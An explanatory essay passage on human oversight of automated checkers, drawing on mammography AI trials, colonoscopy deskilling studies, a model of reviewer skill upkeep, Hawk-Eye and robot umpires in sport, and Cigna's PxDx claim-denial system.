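These experiments cannot show whether patients do better or worse when a screening programme adopts AI. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, was the first randomised trial to test this. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI therefore replaced the second reader for about 92% of the women in its group. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but were instructed to do so only at the end of the reading.

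Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected a high score to make radiologists more willing to recall a woman, and a low score to reduce false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of those with a score of 10, but in only about one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7. The design therefore creates a large group of examinations in which cancer is very rare, and people tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare.

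The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
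| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the programme found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The fall in interval cancers is less certain, because the rate was 12% lower with AI but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates this result. The trial did achieve its main aim, which was to rule out an increase in that rate of more than 20%.

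Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, most of the extra ones would probably have surfaced only after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them early raises the 80.5% figure without preventing an interval cancer. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

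Results from ordinary screening programmes are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while the reading workload fell by a third. In Germany, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences may have contributed.

Radiologists in MASAI were instructed to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. This is evidence that they did not rubber-stamp the AI's alarms, but it gives little indication of how carefully they read examinations with low scores.

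Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the researchers are running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. They can then compare low-score examinations whose readers knew the score with those whose readers did not. This would come close to measuring h1 and h0, the reviewer's miss rates with and without the checker, though the control group had two readers.

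Detection showed no sign of getting worse as the trial went on. The AI group's lead in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the system and perhaps trusting it more, but the increase could be due to chance. Lång and colleagues had warned that good trial results might encourage over-reliance, and 20 months may be too short to see that effect.

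Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez as saying the trial was also limited because it took place in one country, with one AI system and mostly experienced readers.

### How both results can be true

The laboratory studies measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measures the overall result across all cases. The AI was wrong very often in the laboratory, giving the wrong category for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of Dratsch's experiment and missing 35% of the cancers in Taib's. Among MASAI's first 80,000 women, only six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group had AI scores of 1 to 7, the nearest equivalent to an all-clear.

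A rough calculation shows how little such errors might affect the total. Suppose low scores misled MASAI's radiologists as badly as missing marks misled Taib's readers, so that the radiologists caught only 39% of the cancers with low scores. Since they found six, about 15 would have been present. At the unaided rate of 71%, they would have found about 11, so the false all-clears would have made them miss about five more. The AI group as a whole still found 41 more cancers than the control group. Automation bias could therefore have been as strong throughout the trial as in the laboratory without reversing the trial's result.

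The actual harm could be greater. Two readers would probably have caught more than 71%, and each AI error may influence readers more in practice than in an experiment. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes during an experiment has good reason to become suspicious, while a screening radiologist may read thousands of low-score examinations before seeing one with a visible cancer.

The human second check that MASAI compared with AI may not have been fully independent. Skåne's second readers can see the first reader's decision, and in the inspection experiment described earlier, second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching.

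### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. The idea is that someone who has already examined the evidence will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 48 participants. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

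The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also did not match the sound, which was a further clue that something had broken.

As the AI became less accurate, so did participants' final answers, which fell from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

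The evidence for no overall benefit is stronger than the evidence for harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but judging by the averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the last block about one time in eleven. Using an AI that is wrong every time is also an extreme test.

The accuracy of the answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not decline significantly over the session, so people often had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in those first answers still fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked about changes.

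A mammography experiment led by Pesapane also found little benefit from having radiologists decide before seeing the AI's rating. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers had shifted the AI's rating by one category in 30% of them. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they gave their own rating first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

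Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI cut both figures by about half, but the session with heatmaps came last. Also, if the researchers altered the ratings but not the heatmaps, mismatches between the two may have revealed some of the errors. In his later commentary, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can also make a wrong assessment more convincing. He still advises radiologists to read the image before opening the AI's output.

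Having radiologists decide before they see the AI's result may have other benefits, such as preserving skill, which the evidence from colonoscopy addresses more directly. But it seems to offer little protection against a wrong AI if the same person can quietly change their answer afterwards. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists also finished their readings without the AI's result, but a consensus meeting then considered the examinations that either they or the AI had flagged. A radiologist's suspicion therefore reached a second person before anyone could dismiss it because of an AI all-clear.

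## Colonoscopy: what remains when the AI is switched off

In the mammography experiments, radiologists made mistakes when shown wrong AI advice. Colonoscopy researchers have asked how well doctors do without AI once they are used to its help. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

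If doctors find fewer adenomas with the software off, they may be looking less carefully, or they may have lost some of their ability to spot them. Someone who is inattentive can recover as soon as they decide to concentrate, but regaining lost ability takes practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes what looks like a loss of ability among accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

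### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, while doctors were getting used to the software.

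The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate of 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so a lower detection rate could mean either that the doctors got worse or that their patients had fewer adenomas. The study also had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

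Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. However, they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences between the two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

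Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The rate fell most in the two clinics where it was initially highest, as it would if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. But the rate fell in all four clinics, so all four would have to have had high initial rates by chance at the same time.

On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have brought these clinics to about 34%. Whatever lowered detection with the AI off therefore seems to have lowered it with the AI on too. This could be because the patients changed, or because doctors became less careful all the time and the software made up for part of the loss.

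The software's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups were also using it on other patients.

### Attention or ability?

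Although the paper's title refers to deskilling, its evidence for a loss of ability is weak. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time are unlikely to explain the result, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change within a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that three months of AI use weakened those skills. The doctors also kept practising. Even excluding screening, they did 82% as many colonoscopies without AI as before. The researchers' explanation is that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which mostly describes a lapse in effort and attention rather than a loss of skill.

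The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths. They found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, although these are small numbers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces colorectal cancer.

*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* gives a clearer example of a lapse, from 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, the detection rate was 49.9% for the first three procedures of a doctor's day but 39.9% for later ones. Without AI, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%, so the AI's advantage had disappeared by the later procedures. A drop within a single day is too quick to be a loss of skill, and the researchers suspect that doctors grow tired of the alerts.

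van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, offer a more positive interpretation. Doctors whose software reliably spots growths may practise spotting them less and spend more effort on other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it gives little indication of whether they redirected their effort in this way.

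The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, as does Omer Ahmad of University College London in a commentary described in The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. That seems sensible, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate fell on those days. If the fall was real, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it.

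In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

### Two more reassuring studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Norway's quality registry records how often doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they used that measure instead of the adenoma detection rate.

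| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The confidence intervals allow for a fall in the odds of detection of up to 24% for the experienced doctors and 21% for the inexperienced ones, so a lasting drop as large as the 31% found in Poland is unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would make it a lapse.

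But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to be harmed. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They would probably have improved over that time anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

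*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, however, Henry and East (2026) point out that in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm, too large for such software to make much difference, and that the two patient groups probably differed in ways the matching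 had missed.

The reply is plausible, since a box round a tiny polyp seems unlikely to make a doctor overlook a two-centimetre tumour. But if the rooms without AI received patients with more disease, detection rates there would overstate the doctors' skill. So if the reply is right, the software did not cause the missed cancers, but the evidence that doctors kept their skills is also weaker.

Trainees risk never acquiring the skill at all. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports an editorial's warning that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the AI is removed. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

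### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

The colonoscopy studies leave open what happens when an organisation deliberately cuts back on practice. Gan and Gan model that decision. In their model, a reviewer's skill and the checker's information both help to separate errors from acceptable work. They measure this ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as the two become easier to tell apart. Independent evidence adds up when d′ is squared:

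d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is what people can detect without special training, K is the skill they gain from training and practice, and G is the information the checker provides, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of acceptable items, they catch a share of errors equal to Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below x.

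Extra evidence of either kind helps less the more of it there already is. Suppose training raises K from 1 to 2. With no checker, the share of errors caught rises from 30% to 44%. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), it rises from 59% to 68%, and with a strong one (G = 16), it rises only from 99.4% to 99.6%. An organisation with the strong checker therefore gains almost nothing from the extra training while the checker works.

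Skill also fades, by 15% per period in the illustration, unless the organisation replaces it through training or by having people do some routine work themselves. The organisation chooses the amount of upkeep that minimises the sum of its cost and the expected harm from missed errors. The better the checker, the less upkeep the organisation chooses. The table shows where each organisation ends up after its checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

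| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would catch 12.6%, so the reviewers in the last row are not much better than beginners when the checker fails. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining immediately.

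In this model, skill declines even though nobody is careless. The organisation foresees the loss and bears all the harm from missed errors, but accepts the loss because the checker rarely fails. Over the long run, it misses fewer errors with the best checker than with the worst (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but it misses more when the checker fails (41.3% compared with 23.0%).

An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to maintain skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. Making organisations pay for more of the harm they cause would narrow that gap, but it would not make them maintain enough skill to meet a fixed minimum during every failure.

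All these figures are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of failures rather than measuring them. They also assume that the checker's evidence is independent of the reviewer's, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that the organisation notices immediately when it fails. If nobody noticed a failure, retraining would not start and people might go on trusting the checker. The result also depends on reviewers' skill being useful while the checker is working. If their skill mattered only during failures, a better checker would not by itself make it less valuable.

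Human skill and an AI checker can instead reinforce each other. In the model, this happens only when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (below about 2.3%) and catches fewer than half of the errors. Evidence from either source alone then seldom justifies an alarm, but their combined evidence can. Outside the model, a tool might produce information that only an expert can interpret, which would make training more valuable. But if a checker can catch at least half the errors with only an untrained person's help, the model predicts that improving the checker will reduce investment in skill.

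The Polish results provide limited support for this mechanism because those doctors still practiced a good deal without AI. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the study cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort or a change in patients. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it.

### Rules that preserve practice

In some industries, regulators set the minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan report that US rules require a licensed nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role. They also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

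US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. There is some evidence that recent practice matters. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

However, a pilot can fly often and do little of it by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots practise manual flight because using automation did not maintain those skills. A 2016 government audit found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

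### What a rule for reviewers would measure

A useful rule would set a minimum for how many errors a reviewer catches without the AI checker, because a reviewer could meet a minimum number of hours or approvals by clicking through the checker's verdicts. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among items that someone has already verified, switching the checker off, and counting both the errors that reviewers catch and their false alarms. The planted errors should be the kind the organisation needs people to catch, and should include unfamiliar cases if those are where the checker usually fails.

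A reviewer who catches half the planted errors and wrongly flags 5% of the clean items has a d′ of about 1.6. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would require a d′ of about 2.9. A test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean items estimates d′ with a standard error of roughly 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish those two levels easily. Reliably detecting a small decline from one test to the next would take more items, longer gaps between tests or results pooled across several people.

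Testing the reviewer alone, the checker alone and then both together can also reveal automation bias. Suppose the reviewer's d′² is 2.71 and the checker's is 6.25. If their evidence is independent and the reviewer uses all of it, their combined d′² should be 8.96. A lower value means they share blind spots or the reviewer isn't making full use of the checker's evidence, perhaps because the reviewer defers to its verdicts.

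An announced test mainly measures ability, because people concentrate when they know they are being tested. Hiding errors in ordinary work, as was done with cancers among routine mammograms, also tests attention. An organisation could run both tests with the checker off. Reviewers who do well only on the announced test are having lapses of attention, and more training will probably not help them much. Reviewers who do badly on both need practice. A clinic cannot plant adenomas in patients, so it would have to use recorded or simulated examinations for the announced test and watch detection rates on AI-off days for signs of lapses.

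Reviewers also need a margin above the minimum skill level, because retraining takes time. If skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, reviewers must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

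## Tennis umpires: people whose calls a machine can overturn

A tennis umpire's mistakes are easy to count, unlike the growths that doctors miss in a colonoscopy, because cameras record where the ball landed. In tennis, the machine also checks a call only after the umpire has made it, so umpires decide without seeing any advice.

Professional tennis reviews umpires' calls with Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path using six to ten cameras. The men's tour first used it for this in March 2006. Up to nine line umpires call balls "in" or "out", and a chair umpire can overrule them. A player who disagrees can challenge the call. A large stadium screen then shows where the ball landed, and if the umpires were wrong, the call is changed immediately. Each player has two or three challenges per set and keeps any that succeed, so players very rarely run out.

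### Counting mistakes that nobody challenged

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's matches played between 2005 and 2008, 109 of them before players could challenge calls. Hawk-Eye recorded every bounce, whether or not anyone challenged the call. At some tournaments it did so even before challenges existed, when broadcasters could show its replays but players could not appeal to them. The researchers could therefore measure umpires against the same standard with and without review.

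The right answer is also less open to dispute in tennis than in content moderation. Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, so it may be wrong about the closest balls, but that was presumably also true before challenges.

The records do not include the umpires' original calls, so Almog and colleagues inferred them. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, someone must have wrongly called it in. If every shot landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, someone must have wrongly called a ball out. Separate records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The researchers checked 144 challenges against video and found that they had matched 136 to the correct point.

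### Which mistakes umpires made

Before review was introduced, umpires made wrong "in" calls on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, less than a third of a ball's width. With review, that error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the ball's position and speed, the score and the type of match. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 percentage points lower.

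Neither estimate is statistically significant by itself. The 95% confidence interval for wrong "in" calls just includes zero, and the one for wrong "out" calls runs from an 11-point fall to a 4-point rise. The evidence that the two error rates moved in opposite directions is stronger. The change in the error rate just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 25.9.

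If an umpire's job is to catch balls that land out, a wrong "in" is a miss and a wrong "out" is a false alarm. Among all balls within 100 mm of the line, the unadjusted miss rate rose from 12.4% to 13.2%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 15.1% to 11.8%. Someone who measured only one of these rates might conclude that review had made umpires careless or more careful, depending on which rate they chose.

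### Why umpires might prefer a wrong "in"

If a ball in a rally lands just out and the umpire calls it in, a successful challenge settles the matter by giving the challenger the point. Calling a ball out when it landed just in is harder to correct, because the call stops play and a successful challenge cannot restart the rally where it was. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and then either award the point or order a replay. Whichever the umpire chooses, one of the players may dispute it.

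A simple rule shows how this could change an umpire's calls. Let p be the umpire's estimate of the probability that the ball was in, L_in the personal cost to the umpire of a wrong "in", and L_out the personal cost of a wrong "out". The umpire does best to call the ball in when:

p > L_in ÷ (L_in + L_out)

If wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls are equally unpleasant for the umpire, the umpire calls a ball in whenever it seems more likely in than out. If a wrong "out" is one and a half times as unpleasant, the umpire calls the ball in whenever the chance that it was in seems higher than 40%. The umpire then makes more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls, despite seeing just as well and trying just as hard. Professionals who fear a lawsuit may similarly favor the mistake that is easier to defend.

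Challenges overturned 33.8% of wrong "in" calls on balls within 100 mm of the line, but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who just wanted fewer reversals therefore had some reason to call more balls out, which makes that motive a weaker explanation for the shift toward calling balls in.

Umpires also adjusted during matches, calling more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call and fewer in after it reversed an "in" call. One analysis found that the response to each additional reversal was 8.9 points larger when the original call was "out". But when Almog and colleagues compared reversals with failed challenges to the same kind of call, the difference between "out" and "in" reversals could have been due to chance. The evidence that umpires react to public correction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they particularly dread reversals of "out" calls.

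An official who helped introduce Hawk-Eye told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training, performance assessment and the pool of umpires had not changed substantially.

### Did umpires try less hard?

Umpires' accuracy provides little evidence that they paid less attention when they could expect a machine to fix their mistakes. On balls within 100 mm of the line, about 14% of their initial calls were wrong before machine review was introduced. The error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The drop could be due to chance, but a rise of more than about half a point is unlikely.

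The error rate fell by 2.3 points for shots other than serves (standard error 1.2) and did not change for serves. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, so concentrating harder may have helped umpires more on the slower shots.

Serves within 20 mm of the line are an exception. Their initial error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. For serves 20 to 100 mm from the line, the rate fell by 1.7 points. If umpires had been paying less attention, they would probably have made more mistakes on those serves too, so a greater willingness to call close balls in seems a better explanation.

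Nobody measured umpires' effort directly. The reversals happened in front of players, spectators and television cameras, so embarrassment may have kept umpires alert. People whose employer corrects their work privately may not stay as careful.

### What the review was worth

A tournament could estimate the value of review by calculating how many of umpires' past mistakes the system would have corrected. That estimate assumes umpires would keep making the same calls. The table shows what happened per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

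| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Umpires' mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Umpires' mistakes with review | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Hawk-Eye is nearly perfect, but about 72% of the umpires' mistakes on these balls went uncorrected because players did not challenge them. The share of mistakes that go uncorrected therefore depends much more on whether players challenge than on how accurate the cameras are.

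Total mistakes fell by 4.9 per 100 calls with review, from 13.9 to 9.0. The fall would have been 3.7 if umpires had kept making their old mistakes and players had caught the same proportion of each kind. If every mistake is equally harmful and correcting one has no downside, the benefit of review was about 32% larger than that simple estimate. The difference comes from the fall in initial mistakes, which could partly be chance.

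Compared with the simple estimate, the umpires' response leaves 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls and 0.39 more wrong "in" calls uncorrected per 100 balls. Review is therefore worth less than the simple estimate if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much damage as a wrong "out" call (1.57 ÷ 0.39).

Almog and colleagues illustrate this with a Hawk-Eye charge of $50,000 for one court for a week, during which umpires might call 625 balls within 100 mm of the line. If a wrong "out" costs the tournament $400 and a wrong "in" costs $4,000, an estimate that ignores how umpires respond to Hawk-Eye puts the savings at about $51,800, which is more than the charge. Accounting for their response lowers the savings to about $46,000, which is less than the charge, even though fewer mistakes remain in total.

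A ratio of ten to one seems extreme for tennis, but the researchers point out that the two kinds of mistake can have very different consequences in medical diagnosis and criminal trials. Correction can also have a downside, such as having to replay a point. If correcting a mistake cost as much as leaving it uncorrected, review would save money only if it led umpires to make fewer mistakes.

### Would a human reviewer have had the same effect?

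Tournaments did not adopt review at random. The seven tournaments without it took place before nearly all of the others and included a larger share of top-tier events. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point contrast shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also could not identify individual umpires, so they could not tell whether the same people had changed how they made calls.

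Hawk-Eye's accuracy limits how far the results apply to other checkers. An umpire can hardly blame the machine for a reversal, but someone reviewed by a less reliable system might dispute its decisions or ignore them. The study also cannot separate the effect of machine review from the effect of review in general, because players on these courts could not challenge the chair umpire's decisions before Hawk-Eye.

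In the online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. They told some participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds compared with 94.

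At equal length, their captions were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI model scored them. Their captions were longer, though, so this does not mean they were worse on average. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by whether they pasted text.

So people can work differently for a machine than for a person. The caption writers produced more for the machine but took less care. Umpires showed no general decline in care, but they had a precise standard to meet and an audience. The caption writers' grader did not correct anything, and nobody exposed their mistakes in public.

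### Baseball's first season of challenges

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone over home plate and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final ruling in public. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those that succeed.

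In the league's 2024 survey, 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation (*Inside Baseball*, 2026). South Korea's top league had already chosen full automation that year and does not allow challenges (Cho and Lee, 2026, *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*). In the American system's first season, the machine overturned 54% of challenged calls (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*).

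Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They estimated the boundary where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply they switched. In 2026 the boundary moved inwards more than the earlier trend predicted, while its sharpness stayed on trend.

When the most common type of fastball passed just outside the strike zone, baseball umpires wrongly called it a strike 25.0% of the time, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. When it passed just inside the zone, they wrongly called it a ball 15.4% of the time, almost exactly as before. As in tennis, the main change seems to have been in which call umpires favored, not in how well they could tell balls from strikes.

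Whether review caused the change in baseball is much less clear. The league redefined the strike zone at the same time, and Lee and colleagues used the 2026 zone to judge calls from every season, so some of the earlier "mistakes" were calls that umpires had made to a different standard. The tennis explanation also does not apply, because baseball has no interrupted rallies to argue about. Fielding teams, which benefit from strikes, challenged more readily than batting teams, so umpires trying to avoid challenges would probably have called more strikes.

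The evidence for short-term reactions is better. After the machine changed a call from ball to strike, umpires called more strikes near the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game. They seemed to adjust the other way after the reverse change, but that could be chance. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of an umpire's next game, although a small one could have persisted. Almog and colleagues also mention a study of the 2026 season by Michopoulos and colleagues, which found that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

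Players left many wrong calls unchallenged in baseball too. When the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches and the team it hurt still had a challenge, batting teams used it about 19% to 30% of the time and fielding teams 31% to 65%. Their decisions followed the information they had on the field more closely than the pitch's exact position, so the machine was unlikely to review a wrong call that looked right to the players.

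## Health insurance: doctors who sign denials in batches

Patients rarely challenge their insurers, just as tennis players leave most wrong calls unchallenged. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its PxDx system. Most wrong denials will therefore stand unless someone catches them before the insurer sends them. Many states require a doctor to review denials first, and lawsuits now accuse Cigna of having doctors sign them without reviewing them.

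### How PxDx works

PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that Cigna staff had made a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each claim with the list. If the treatment matches the diagnosis, Cigna can pay automatically. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files.

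PxDx, which Cigna adopted more than a decade ago, uses rule-based matching against a list, not machine learning. In its formal answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The software still acts as a checker placed before a human reviewer. A doctor who signs off here is refusing a payment, so the error to catch is a wrong denial.

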